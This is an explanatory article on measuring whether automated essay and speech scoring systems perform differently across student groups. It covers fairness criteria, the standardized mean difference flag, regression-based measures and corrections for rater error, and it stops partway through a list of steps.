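# Testing educational AI for differences in performance across student groups

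## What it means for an AI system to work worse for some students

Schools, universities and testing companies use artificial intelligence to score student work, predict which students will struggle, and give advice on drafts and exercises. Such a system can closely match expert judgment overall and still make more errors, or errors that lean in one direction, for students who share a first language, race, disability or level of earlier attainment. Subgroup testing means measuring a system's performance separately for each group and comparing the results. Its methods come partly from educational measurement, where researchers have studied test bias for more than half a century, and partly from machine learning, where most work on fairness dates from the past ten years or so.

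### The systems

Automated scoring, in which a computer model assigns the scores, has the longest history. Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey, in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), trace it to Ellis Page, who in the 1960s picked 30 things a computer could extract from a typed essay, such as word count, number of commas and average sentence length. Page used them in a linear regression to predict human scores, and they accounted for about half of the variation in those scores. The testing company ETS's e-rater system still had this structure when its developers described it in 2006, but it used ten measures that were more refined, such as the rate of grammatical errors and the sophistication of the vocabulary. Newer systems use far more features, or neural networks that derive their own. Developers still train these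 systems by giving a model responses that people have already scored and adjusting it until its output comes close to those scores.

A model trained on scored writing learns which features went with high scores in its training sample. If that sample included few students from some group, or if long sentences go with good writing in one group and with run-on sentences in another, the training procedure does not guarantee that the model will work equally well for each group.

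Johnson and McCaffrey report that automated systems have scored tens of millions of responses from American school pupils, and that some states use them to score every written response in their testing programmes. Testing companies also use them on millions of responses a year from high-stakes examinations, including the GRE for graduate admission and the TOEFL and Duolingo tests of English.

Nitin Madnani, Aoife Cahill and Anastassia Loukina explain elsewhere in Yaneva and von Davier's volume that a model that judges writing quality may carry over to a new essay question, whereas one that judges whether a short science answer is correct may need fresh training for each new question. Systems that score speech usually begin by using automatic speech recognition to turn the recording into words, and mistakes at this stage can affect the score. A student whose accent the recogniser handles badly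 may lose marks for words they pronounced intelligibly. Madnani and colleagues note that developers may have to update the recogniser when the mix of test-takers changes.

Some models use records such as attendance and grades to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a student dropping out. They flag students whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold, and staff then offer those students help or take other action. The estimates are compared with whether the outcome later occurs, so evaluating them does not require human ratings.

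Tutoring and feedback tools are the newest of these uses at scale. In its *President's Message* (2026), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American professional body for testing specialists, lists feedback and personalised support among the things AI is expanding, alongside scoring and writing test questions. These tools are also the hardest to test, because a comment on a draft has no single correct value to measure errors against.

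### Constructs, ratings and true scores

Testing specialists judge whether a score is wrong by reference to the construct, the knowledge or skill that the test's designers want to measure. The construct determines which differences between students should affect the score. Spelling is part of the construct in most tests of writing, but, as Yaneva and von Davier point out, it isn't in a test of a medical student's clinical reasoning. A model that marks down sound reasoning because of misspellings is measuring something outside the construct. The test questions can cause the same problem. *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, from the Center for Assessment, gives the example of a maths test whose wording is hard to read, which creates a barrier for some students but not others.

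Nobody can observe a construct directly, so developers fall back on people. A human rating is the score that one trained rater gives a response, following a written set of criteria. Raters disagree, and one reader's 3 may be another's 4. The true score is the average that a response would get from all the qualified raters who might have read it. Johnson and McCaffrey write the relation as

H = T + ε

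where H is one human rating, T is the true score, and ε is the error that comes from having drawn this rater and no other. An essay that half of all possible raters would mark 3 and half would mark 4 has a true score of 3.5, though no single rater will ever award it.

"True score" is a technical term here for the consensus of raters about one response. If raters in general mark down a dialect that the scoring criteria do not penalise, the true score contains that prejudice, and a model that reproduces the true score perfectly will too. An essay's true score also differs from the student's writing ability, which Johnson and McCaffrey define as the average of true scores over all the questions that could have appeared on the test.

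A subgroup is a set of students who share a characteristic. When analysts compare two subgroups, they call the one whose treatment is in question the focal group and the one used as the baseline the reference group. In a test of an essay scorer, the focal group might be English language learners, students whom their school has officially identified as still learning English, and the reference group might be all other students. Subgroups can also be defined by prior achievement, which is a student's attainment measured before or separately from the score being tested. A scorer might work well for strong writers and badly for weak ones. Since prior achievement often differs between racial or language groups, that fault can appear to be tied to race or language.

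### Four kinds of gap

People who say an AI system is "biased against" a group may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most visible difference between groups is a gap in average scores. Suppose a model gives the reference group an average of 4.0 on a six-point scale and the focal group an average of 3.5. If the average true scores are also 4.0 and 3.5, the model has reproduced a difference that raters see in the work. That difference may be real, for example because one group has had less teaching in the language of the test. It may also come from badly chosen questions or from the raters. Since a faulty model could also produce a gap in averages, we can conclude very little about the model from the gap alone.

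An accuracy gap is a difference between groups in how often, or by how much, the machine's scores differ from the true scores in either direction. Suppose a model scores 80% of reference-group essays and 60% of focal-group essays correctly, and its errors in each group are one point too high as often as one point too low. Each group's average machine score then equals its average true score. Comparing group averages would not reveal the problem, even though a focal-group student is twice as likely to get a wrong score.

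Systematic over- or under-scoring means that a model's errors for a group tend to go in one direction. Johnson and McCaffrey call this differential prediction bias, where a subgroup's machine scores are lower or higher than expected from the true scores of its members' responses. It can occur even when the model is equally accurate for both groups. If the model misses by one point on a fifth of the essays in each group, but always scores too high in one group and too low in the other, the groups' average scores will differ by 0.4 points for work of the same quality. Brent Bridgeman and colleagues found a systematic difference of this kind in 2012 when they compared machine scores with human scores by examinees' background. Chinese examinees did relatively better with the machine, and Arabic and Hindi speakers did relatively worse.

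The effect of a model's errors on students depends as much on the decision being made as on the model. An error of half a point in a comment on a practice draft may do a student no harm. But suppose the pass mark is 4, and the model wrongly gives a 3 to one in ten of the essays that deserve exactly a 4, in every group. If 30% of the focal group's essays deserve exactly a 4 and only 5% of the reference group's do, the model wrongly fails 3% of the focal group and 0.5% of the reference group. The focal group's rate of wrongful fails is six times as high, even though the model's error rate at the pass mark is the same for both groups. Sending every narrow fail to a human reader could remove most of that gap without any change to the model.

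### How an average hides a disparity

Developers commonly report one figure for accuracy over all students, and that figure weights each group by its size. Take a model that is right for 92% of students in a majority making up nine tenths of the population, and for 70% of the remaining tenth:

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.8%

Among 10,000 students, the model makes 720 errors on the 9,000 in the majority group and 300 on the 1,000 in the smaller group, so a tenth of the students account for 29% of the errors. A buyer who sees only the overall accuracy of 89.8% would have little reason to suspect that the model is wrong for 30% of the smaller group.

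Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy for the minority falls. If a new version raises accuracy for the majority to 94% but lowers it to 60% for the minority, overall accuracy rises to 90.6%, and a developer who watches only that figure will record an improvement. The smaller the group, the harder it is to see its lower accuracy in the total. If the minority were 2% of the population instead of 10%, the original model would score almost 91.6% overall, within half a point of its accuracy for the majority. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of students. In a district where the two groups were equal in size, the original model would be right only 81% of the time.

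Reporting results by subgroup solves the arithmetic problem. It leaves open which results ought to be equal.

### Three formal criteria

Machine-learning researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, and most come down to a few conditions on how three variables relate. Johnson and McCaffrey, following a summary by Solon Barocas and colleagues, apply these conditions to scoring. The variables are the machine score (M), the true score (T) and the group (G). The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "given".

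- Independence: M ⊥ G. Machine scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation: M ⊥ G | T. Among students with the same true score, the machine score does not depend on group.
- Sufficiency: T ⊥ G | M. Among students with the same machine score, the true score does not depend on group.

Separation fails when equally good work earns different scores depending on the student's group. For example, it fails if, among essays with a true score of 4, the model gives an average of 3.9 to those from the reference group and 3.5 to those from the focal group. Separation applies to the scoring model an idea that specialists have long used to test individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another among students of equal ability.

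Sufficiency compares the true scores of essays that received the same machine score. If essays that the model scored 3 have an average true score of 3.0 in the reference group and 3.4 in the focal group, a machine score of 3 means different things for the two groups, and a teacher or admissions officer who reads it the same way for everyone will underrate the focal group. A model that predicts the true score as well as its inputs allow will satisfy this criterion if those inputs capture every aspect of the responses on which the groups perform differently. This condition is hard to meet. For example, raters may reward a well-built argument that the model has no feature to detect, and if one group is better at building arguments, its true scores will be higher on average than its machine scores.

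Separation matters most directly to a student who asks whether the same work would have earned another student the same score, while sufficiency matters to whoever has to act on the score. An imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both when the groups differ in their true scores, so a tester has to decide which one is required for the way the score will be used.

Both criteria can apply to a single question or to a whole test. In Johnson and McCaffrey's analysis, meeting one of them on every question is sufficient to make the test fair, but not necessary. A model may capture only part of what raters reward in an essay. The part it misses may reflect the writer's general ability, which differs between groups. The question will then fail the criterion even though group membership has no direct effect on the machine score. A failure on one question is therefore a reason to look further, but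 it doesn't prove that the final result is unfair.

### Why equal averages are the wrong target, and a reply

Johnson and McCaffrey accept separation and sufficiency as reasonable definitions for assessment but reject independence as too strict, because groups may truly differ in the skill being measured. In the earlier example, the two groups had average true scores of 4.0 and 3.5. To satisfy independence, a developer would have to close the half-point gap in the machine scores, for instance by adding half a point to every essay from the lower-scoring group. Two essays of identical quality would then get different scores depending on the writer's group. In Johnson and McCaffrey's terms, the adjustment would be unfair to the group with the higher level of the skill. It would also make the scores useless for showing where students need more teaching, which is one of their better purposes.

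Johnson and McCaffrey report a serious reply from Caroline Gipps and Gordon Stobart, who argued in 2004 that a standardised test loses its claim to impartiality "if equality of educational opportunity does not precede the test". Students who never had a qualified writing teacher will write worse essays. A model that scores those essays exactly as it scores everyone else's satisfies separation, but its scores still reflect the unequal schooling. Johnson and McCaffrey agree that equal functioning for students of equal ability is not enough, and that any judgment of fairness must also consider the opportunity to learn.

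The reply is right about what people may do with scores, but it is a weaker argument for making independence a rule for scoring models. Giving extra points to students who were taught less does not teach them what they missed, and it hides the evidence that they missed it. Unequal opportunity should be addressed in the decisions that follow, such as whether to hold a student back over a low score or spend money on the school. A scoring model can pass every test of separation and still be part of an unjust system, and a subgroup test of the model will not detect that.

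### The professional definition of fairness

The main professional guidance in the United States takes the wider view. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and NCME jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition dates from 2014. Nearly all state assessment programmes cite the *Standards*, and courts up to the Supreme Court have done so, according to a briefing of the same title held soon after publication (Camara, 2014).

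The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines fairness as "responsiveness to individual characteristics and testing contexts" so that scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. Validity here means the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Under this definition, a fair test measures the same construct in everyone who takes it, and its scores mean the same thing for all of them. It does not advantage or disadvantage anyone because of characteristics irrelevant to the construct. Its developers must also consider the whole intended population at every stage, from design to the use of results.

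Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the revision, explained that the committee had gathered the material on fairness into one chapter and made it a foundation of the book, equal in standing to validity and reliability. The committee also asked users of high-stakes tests to consider whether a low score might be due to a lack of opportunity to learn. The official guidance now includes part of Gipps and Stobart's objection.

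The statistical criteria cover only part of this definition. They compare scores across groups after students have responded, so they cannot show whether a student with a disability could operate the test software, or whether the essay topic assumed experiences that some students never had. Johnson and McCaffrey relay advice from several testing organisations to look beyond statistics and examine the training samples, the features in the model, the raters and the effects on test-takers.

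A revision of the *Standards* is under way but had not appeared by early December 2026. The three sponsors named the revision committee in June 2024 (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). AERA and NCME scheduled three joint sessions for spring 2026 to update their members and collect comments, with one on the foundations chapters on 10 April (NCME, *2026 Annual Meeting*, 2026) and another on the operations chapters, including scoring. NCME has since called for volunteers for a task force on validity, fairness and quality in assessments that use AI, but its announcements through the autumn include no new edition. The current edition predates the large language models that many newer scoring and feedback tools use. It does cover automated scoring, and its definition of fairness makes no exception for machine-produced scores.

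### Why the check belongs before use

Dividing essays among many human raters limits the harm any one rater's bias can do. If 200 raters share 100,000 essays, a rater who dislikes a turn of phrase common among speakers of one language will read only about 500 of them, and a second reader may catch some of the resulting errors. Raters' individual quirks differ, and random assignment spreads their effects across students of every group. Using many raters offers no protection against a prejudice they share.

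A model that scores 100,000 essays is in effect a single rater. If it has learned to penalise a particular turn of phrase, it does so for every student who uses it, in every school that bought the system. The errors do not cancel out, and scoring the essays again with the same model will only produce the same errors. Students may already have lost places or repeated courses because of them by the time a pattern shows in the results.

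Lauress Wise, the other co-chair of the 2014 revision, said at Camara's briefing that developers should collect evidence of validity before a test's first use and keep analysing data while it is in operation, and that the evidence has to be stronger where the consequences for individuals or society are important. Some faults emerge only in practice, when students differ from those in the trial sample or schools use the scores in a way nobody planned. A change to the software can also mean that earlier test results no longer hold. Madnani and colleagues, in Yaneva and von Davier's volume, want developers to check accuracy, validity and fairness again each time they add a model to a scoring system or update an existing one, even if the component, such as the speech recogniser, doesn't assign scores itself.

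## Comparing machine scores with human scores, group by group

Testers usually look for such gaps by having people and the machine score the same responses and comparing the two sets of scores within each group. The results are easy to misread because the most common statistic can flag a model whose scores do not depend on group membership, or fail to flag one that favours one group over another.

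### Setting up the comparison

Developers set aside some of the human-scored responses before training a model. A model can fit its training responses far more closely than new ones, so only the held-out responses give a fair estimate of its accuracy. After training, the model scores the held-out responses, and the tester then has a human score (H), a machine score (M) and the student's group for each one.

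The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes this procedure on a very large scale. Cambium Assessment's engine scored the 9.69 million responses that pupils wrote for the state's reading and language arts tests that spring. Cambium used 70% of its sample of human-scored responses to train the final models, 15% to fit the step that combines their outputs, and the last 15% to check the results. The engine also sent about 10% of all responses, picked at random, to human raters, who did not see the machine's scores. The agency used this random sample to compare human and machine scores for each student group.

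The random selection matters because raters in Texas also scored responses for which the engine had reported low confidence, and the engine agreed with the raters less often on those. If the agency had included those responses in the comparison, the engine would have looked less accurate than it was, especially for any group whose writing often triggered the low-confidence rule.

### Agreement within each group

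The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of responses on which H and M match exactly. But two raters who both give mostly 3s will often match by luck, and this percentage treats a miss of three points like a miss of one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. It compares the average squared difference between H and M with the average that random pairing of the same scores would produce:

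QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference under random pairing)

Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because QWK squares the differences, a two-point miss costs four times as much as a one-point miss. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a free program that tests scoring models, gives an equivalent formula that also works for unrounded scores:

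QWK = 2 Cov(M, H) / [Var(M) + Var(H) + (M̄ − H̄)²]

Here M̄ and H̄ are the average machine and human scores, Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together.

QWK is a weak test for systematic under-scoring. Suppose a group's human scores have a variance of 1.0, its machine scores have a variance of 0.8, and their covariance is 0.7. If the two averages are equal, QWK is 1.4 / 1.8, or 0.78. If the machine scores are 0.3 points too low on average, QWK falls only to 1.4 / 1.89, or 0.74. It would fall by the same amount if they were 0.3 points too high, so the tester cannot tell from QWK whether the machine scored the group too high or too low.

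QWK is also hard to compare between groups because it depends on how much each group's scores vary. For example, a model might reproduce the human score plus a random error with a variance of 0.3 in every group. In a group whose human scores have a variance of 1.0, QWK is 2.0 / 2.3, or 0.87. In a group whose human scores have a variance of 0.4, it is 0.8 / 1.1, or 0.73. QWK makes the model look less accurate for the second group, even though the errors are the same size in both.

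### The standardized mean difference and the 0.10 flag

To find out whether a group's scores go up or down, testers use the standardized mean difference (SMD). For group g,

SMD = (M̄ − H̄) / s

where both averages are for that group and s is a standard deviation, which puts tests with different scales on a common footing. If a group averages 3.5 from human raters and 3.4 from the machine, and s is 1.0, its SMD is −0.10. A negative value means that the machine is harsher than the raters, and a positive value means that it is more lenient.

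The 0.10 figure comes from guidance that ETS researchers published in 2012. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, recommended four checks across subgroups:

- The SMD between human and machine scores should be small for each subgroup, with an absolute value below 0.10.
- The association between human and machine scores should be similar across subgroups.
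- Testers should estimate the reliability of the test scores for each subgroup.
- Machine scores should predict some outside measure, such as another test or later grades, about equally well in each subgroup.

Only the first check had a numerical cutoff, and it became the usual test of fairness. A 2021 competition to score answers to National Assessment of Educational Progress questions by machine required only that fairness test.

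Testers apply looser limits to the whole population. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports three widely accepted limits: a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70, human-machine agreement less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters, and an overall SMD below 0.15. Testers use 0.70 because a correlation of that size corresponds to about half of the variance in the scores. Texas used versions of all three limits and added one for exact agreement. These limits are rules of thumb, and testers decide separately what to do when a model breaks one.

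A recent result shows why a tester should check the overall SMD before the SMDs of the groups. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small neural language model on 10,875 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12 and tested it on 2,000 others. QWK ranged from 0.806 for Asian pupils to 0.836 for White pupils. SMDs ranged from 0.146 for White pupils to 0.178 for a category that combined several small groups. All five groups were over the 0.10 limit, but so was the population as a whole, at 0.153. The model scored every group too high by about the same amount, and the groups' SMDs differed by at most 0.032.

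The researchers then used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write extra training essays for every group except White pupils. The SMDs fell in all four versions of the experiment, which Badola and colleagues interpret as a reduction in bias. In one version, however, the SMD for White pupils fell from about 0.15 to 0.03, although the researchers had added no essays for them. The gap between the highest and lowest groups stayed at about 0.03 in that version and grew to between 0.04 and 0.07 in the others. The extra essays seem to have corrected a general leniency without reducing the differences between groups. Those differences may be due to chance anyway, since the two smallest groups had only about 100 test essays each. The researchers also used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each model, so the results probably make the models look slightly better than they are.

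### Which standard deviation?

Testers calculate the SMD in different ways. Williamson and colleagues divided the mean difference by a standard deviation pooled from the group's own human and machine scores. Other testers standardize first. They convert each human score to a z-score, its distance from the whole sample's average human score in standard deviations, and convert the machine scores in the same way, using their own average and standard deviation. The group's SMD is then the average of z(M) − z(H) among its members. This method removes any leniency or harshness that applies equally to everyone, so it would have shown at once that the groups in Badola's test hardly differed.

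RSMTool now uses the second method. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, released the program because many people who build scoring models come from machine learning and do not know the checks that testing specialists expect. It calculates accuracy for each subgroup, compares old and new versions of a model, and shows whether individual features, such as a measure of grammar, differ between groups among students with the same score. Early versions used the Williamson formula for subgroups, but the developers dropped it in version 7.0 because they found its results "very sensitive to score distributions". They now call the standardized version the difference between standardized means. Some researchers still call both versions SMD, so readers comparing two reports have to check which formula each one uses.

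### Three regressions in place of one number

Whichever denominator is used, a group's SMD may be large either because the model gives its members different scores than other students for equal work, or because the model is imperfect and the group's work is better or worse than average. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) proposed three measures to separate these possibilities. Each uses a regression, which estimates how much of the variation in one quantity is associated with differences in others.

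| Measure | Quantity to explain | Explained by | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy (OSA) | (M − H)² | Group | Whether errors are larger in some groups |
| Overall score difference (OSD) | M − H | Group | Whether errors lean up or down in some groups |
| Conditional score difference (CSD) | M − H | Group, after allowing for H | Whether students with the same human score get different machine scores |

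Each regression gives an R², the share of the variation that group membership accounts for. For CSD, the tester fits one regression with the human score alone and another with the human score and group, and takes the increase in R². CSD is the closest of the three measures to a test of separation, with the human score used in place of the true score. The regressions also estimate how far each group differs from a reference group, in score points.

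It is necessary to report both the average scoring error for each group and the share of the variation in errors that group membership explains. Scoring errors vary so much from one response to the next that group membership can explain only a few per cent of that variation, even when one group loses a third of a point on average.

RSMTool has included the three measures since version 7.0. Its documentation describes M − H as the "absolute error", which normally means the size of the error without its sign, but the program keeps the sign (Loukina, Biggs and Madnani, *Source code for rsmtool.fairness_utils*). Without it, neither OSD nor CSD could distinguish harshness from leniency.

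### Four simulated models

Loukina and colleagues tried out the measures on recordings from a large test of spoken English, in which each person answers six questions, speaking for 45 seconds or a minute on each. They chose 742 speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, so that no language would dominate the training. This gave them 26,710 responses from 4,452 people. They trained their models on three quarters of the data and kept 6,768 responses, from 188 people per language, for testing.

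Trained raters had scored each response from 1 to 4. Most responses had only one rating. When two raters had scored the same test-set response, their scores correlated at 0.66. The researchers knew that human ratings contain errors, but they treated the scores as correct for the study.

They began with four artificial models, designed so that anyone could say in advance which ones were fair:

- The random model drew a number by chance and had no information about the response.
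- The perfect model used the human score plus a little random noise. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.97.
- The almost perfect model was the same but with more noise, which brought the correlation down to 0.83.
- The metadata model used only the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test. Its correlation was still 0.44, because average scores differed so much between countries.

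Only the metadata model used anything related to first language. The SMDs, which the researchers calculated from z-scores, were as follows.

| First language | Average human score | Random | Perfect | Almost perfect | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.40 |
| German | 3.35 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |
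| Korean | 2.63 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.27 |

The metadata model failed for every language, as it should, but the almost perfect model also failed. By the 0.10 rule, it under-scored German speakers and over-scored Japanese speakers, even though it had no information about their language beyond what the human scores contained.

The two flags arose because the German and Japanese speakers had different mixes of scores. Raters gave 80% of all responses a 2 or a 3, and the model's predictions leaned towards the middle. On average, it scored responses that deserved a 1 too high by 0.35 standard deviations and those that deserved a 2 too high by 0.17. It scored 3s too low by 0.05 and 4s too low by 0.29. These errors were the same for speakers of every language. But 41% of the German speakers' responses had earned a 4, compared with 2% of the Japanese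 speakers', while 63% of the Japanese speakers' responses had earned a 1 or a 2. Weighting the four errors by each group's mix of scores gives about −0.14 for the German speakers and +0.10 for the Japanese speakers, which matches the two flagged differences apart from rounding.

Loukina and colleagues confirmed this by drawing a smaller sample of 2,700 responses, 450 per language, in which every group had the same mix of human scores. The SMDs of the random, perfect and almost perfect models all fell below 0.02 in absolute value, while those of the metadata model stayed high.

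In the regressions on the full test set, CSD was significant only for the metadata model, where language accounted for 21% of the variation in error after allowing for the human score. But the metadata model had the lowest OSD of the four, at 0.2%, compared with 6% for the almost perfect model and 19% for the random one. A tester who looked only at OSD would therefore have chosen the metadata model. Its OSD is low because it gives most people a score close to the average for their country, so its errors within each group roughly cancel out.

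### Why a fair model fails

The same result follows from a few lines of algebra. Let T be the true score, measured so that its average over all students is zero, and let M be the best linear prediction of T from whatever features the model has. The features are imperfect, so the prediction that makes the squared error smallest stays closer to the average than T does. If r is the correlation between M and T, the variance of this prediction is r² times the variance of T, and its covariance with T equals its own variance. When the relation between the two is a straight line, the average machine score for responses with true score T is therefore

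E[M | T] = r²T

With an r² of 0.70, responses that deserve a score one standard deviation above or below average will, on average, get a score 0.70 standard deviations above or below it.

Now suppose that the model satisfies separation, so that this line is the same for every group. If a group's average true score is μ, its average machine score is r²μ. Its average human score is μ, because the errors of randomly assigned raters cancel out. The expected gap between machine and human scores is

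r²μ − μ = (r² − 1)μ

If r² is 0.70 and a group's average is half a standard deviation above the overall average, the gap is (0.70 − 1) × 0.5, or −0.15. That is well past the 0.10 limit, even though nothing in the model treats the group differently. With the same r², any group whose average is more than a third of a standard deviation from the overall average will fail. The gap is zero only if the prediction is perfect or the group's average equals the overall average.

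The formula closely matches the simulation. In the almost perfect model, r² is about 0.69 and German speakers were about 0.79 standard deviations above average, so the expected gap is −0.24 standard deviations, or about −0.18 points on the four-point scale. The actual average for German speakers fell by 0.19 points, from 3.35 to 3.16.

The SMD in the table is smaller, at −0.13, because converting the machine scores to z-scores stretches them to the same spread as the human scores. The formula then becomes (r − 1)μ when the human scores are treated as true scores, which gives (0.83 − 1) × 0.79 = −0.13. For the same model and responses, the Williamson formula would give a larger SMD of about −0.33, because German speakers' scores varied less than those of the whole sample. Their standard deviation was about 0.57, so a fall of 0.19 points is about a third of a standard deviation within the group.

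The 0.10 rule made more sense in its original setting. ETS was using linear regression at the time and often rescaled the machine scores to match the average and spread of the human ratings. After rescaling, the expected gap is (r / r′ − 1)μ, where r′ is the correlation between a single human rating and the true score. If the machine predicts the true score as well as one rater does, r equals r′ and a fair model will have an SMD of zero. If the machine is more or less accurate than one rater, even a fair model will show a gap.

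The algebra also shows how an unfair model can pass. In the example with a gap of −0.15, suppose the model also added an unearned 0.15 standard deviations to the score of everyone in the group. The two effects would cancel, and the group's SMD would be zero.

### Three real speech-scoring models

Something similar happened when Loukina and colleagues moved on to real models. They used a speech recogniser trained on 800 hours of non-native English and extracted 77 features from each recording. The features covered pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary, but not content, which the human raters had also judged.

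The baseline was a single model with all 77 features, trained on everyone. The second approach used a separate model for each first language. The third removed every feature that differed too much between languages among people with the same human score. The cut-off was 3% of the feature's variance, which left only 34 features. The table shows the share of the variation in error that language accounted for.

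| Model | Correlation with human scores | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 77 features | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate model for each language | 0.72 | 0.3% | Not significant | 13.5% |
| Reduced set, 34 features | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The separate models look best on OSD and worst on CSD. Each one learned the average for its own language, so its errors within that group balanced out and the overall difference vanished. But the model for German speakers pulled uncertain scores towards 3.35, the German average, while the one for Japanese speakers pulled them towards 2.29, so two people who gave equally good answers could get different scores because of their first language. The reduced set of features more than halved the baseline's CSD, but it increased the overall difference and lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.71 to 0.67.

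The baseline's results for individual languages show that an overall comparison can be misleading. Relative to Spanish speakers, Japanese speakers had no significant overall difference between machine and human scores. But among people with the same human score, the machine gave Japanese speakers 0.33 points less. Their scores were generally low, so the machine moved them up towards the middle, as the algebra predicts, and this offset the lower marks for equal work. Both effects were reversed for German speakers. Relative to human scores, their machine scores were 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers' overall, but 0.16 points higher among people with the same human score. When the researchers gave every group the same mix of scores, the German advantage was 0.20 points and the Japanese disadvantage was 0.31.

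The SMD showed only part of this. For Japanese speakers, the baseline model's SMD was −0.26, outside the limit. For German speakers it was 0.08, inside the limit, even though the conditional difference in their favour was significant. With the reduced set of features, the SMD for German speakers was −0.07, so a tester might have thought the model had begun to under-score them. Loukina and colleagues believe it may still have been over-scoring them.

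The conditional differences are also inconclusive because they depend on a single human score that is often wrong. Random errors in that score can produce a conditional difference where none exists. Such errors would tend to favour high-scoring groups such as the German speakers and count against low-scoring ones such as the Japanese speakers, which is the pattern in these results. Missing features could also contribute, since none of these models measured content.

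Loukina and colleagues consider none of the three measures more important in principle. They suggest that equal accuracy may matter most when several countries each use a system separately and nobody compares scores across countries. In a high-stakes international test, where people with different first languages compete for the same places, they would not accept a model that failed on CSD, however accurate it was for each group. That seems right, and it rules out the separate models for such a test, despite their slightly higher correlation with human scores.

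### What an SMD flag still tells a tester

An SMD over the limit is good evidence of how a group's scores will change if the model replaces human raters, even though it is poor evidence that the model treats the group differently. If a testing company replaced its raters with the almost perfect model, German speakers' average score would drop by 0.19 points and, by the same formula, Japanese speakers' average would rise by about 0.14. A university that kept its entry score would then admit fewer German speakers, and anyone comparing results from before and after the change might conclude that German speakers' English had got worse.

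The right remedy depends on the cause of the flag. A developer who took it as a sign of bias might spend months studying how the system handles German accents, and would find nothing. As Loukina and colleagues argue, the developer should instead make the model more accurate for everyone, especially at the top and bottom of the scale. Stretching the machine scores to match the spread of the human scores would also help, cutting the German speakers' loss from 0.19 points to about 0.10. If the flag came with a large conditional difference, as it did for Japanese speakers in the baseline model, the developer would have reason to examine the recogniser and the individual features for that group.

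## Allowing for error and bias in the human scores

When testers compare a scoring model with human ratings, the results can be distorted by random error in each rating and by any bias the raters share. Testers can correct for the random error if some responses have two independent ratings. They cannot detect a bias shared by all the raters from the ratings alone, so they need other evidence if they suspect one.

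### How noisy ratings create a gap

Random error in the human scores has little effect on comparisons of group averages, since harsh and lenient ratings cancel out. It causes problems when a tester matches students on those scores, to calculate the conditional score difference, for example.

In a hypothetical example, a perfect model gives every response its true score. True scores have a variance of 1 within each of two groups, and the groups' averages are 0 and 0.5. Human ratings add random error with a variance of 0.3, so their reliability within each group, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true scores, is 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

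Now compare students from the two groups who all received a rating of 0.25. In the lower-scoring group that is an above-average rating, and some of the students who got it had a lenient rater. Their average true score is only 0.77 × 0.25, or 0.19. In the higher-scoring group the same rating is below average, and some of the students had a harsh rater. Their average true score is 0.5 − 0.77 × 0.25, or 0.31. The model reports these true scores exactly, so it appears to favour the higher-scoring group. The gap is the same at every rating, and a regression of machine score on human score and group will report it as a group effect:

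0.5 − 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.115

The real group effect is zero. The false one arises because error in the human score lowers that score's slope from 1 to 0.77, which statisticians call attenuation. The lower slope no longer accounts for the whole gap between the groups' averages, so the rest appears as an effect of group. For a perfect model, the false effect is (1 − reliability) × (gap between the groups' averages), and it always favours the group with the higher average. A larger sample does not shrink the false effect, but only makes it more statistically significant.

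The same arithmetic applies to the baseline speech-scoring model that Loukina, Madnani and Zechner tested, which seemed to favour German speakers and penalise Japanese speakers. In that study, pairs of human ratings correlated at 0.66. If rater error was about the same for every language, reliability within a language was roughly 0.58. A fair model as accurate as theirs would then have given German speakers about 0.14 points more than Spanish speakers with the same human score, and Japanese speakers about 0.20 points less. The reported differences were 0.16 and 0.33. Rater error could therefore explain nearly all of the German advantage, but it leaves more than a third of the Japanese penalty unexplained.

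### Errors-in-variables regression

*Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023) describes two tests of separation that allow for error in the human scores. One, errors-in-variables regression, estimates the result the regression would have given if the tester could have matched students on their true scores.

The method relies on the fact that a regression needs only the variances of its variables and the covariances between them. Random rater error leaves the covariance between human and machine scores unchanged on average, and likewise the covariance between human scores and group. It inflates only the variance of the human scores. The tester removes the inflation in four steps:

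1. Estimate the error variance from responses that two raters scored independently. Half of the average squared difference between the two ratings is a suitable estimate.
2. Subtract that estimate from the variance of the human scores.
3. Solve the usual regression equations with the reduced variance, which gives an effect for each group relative to a reference group.
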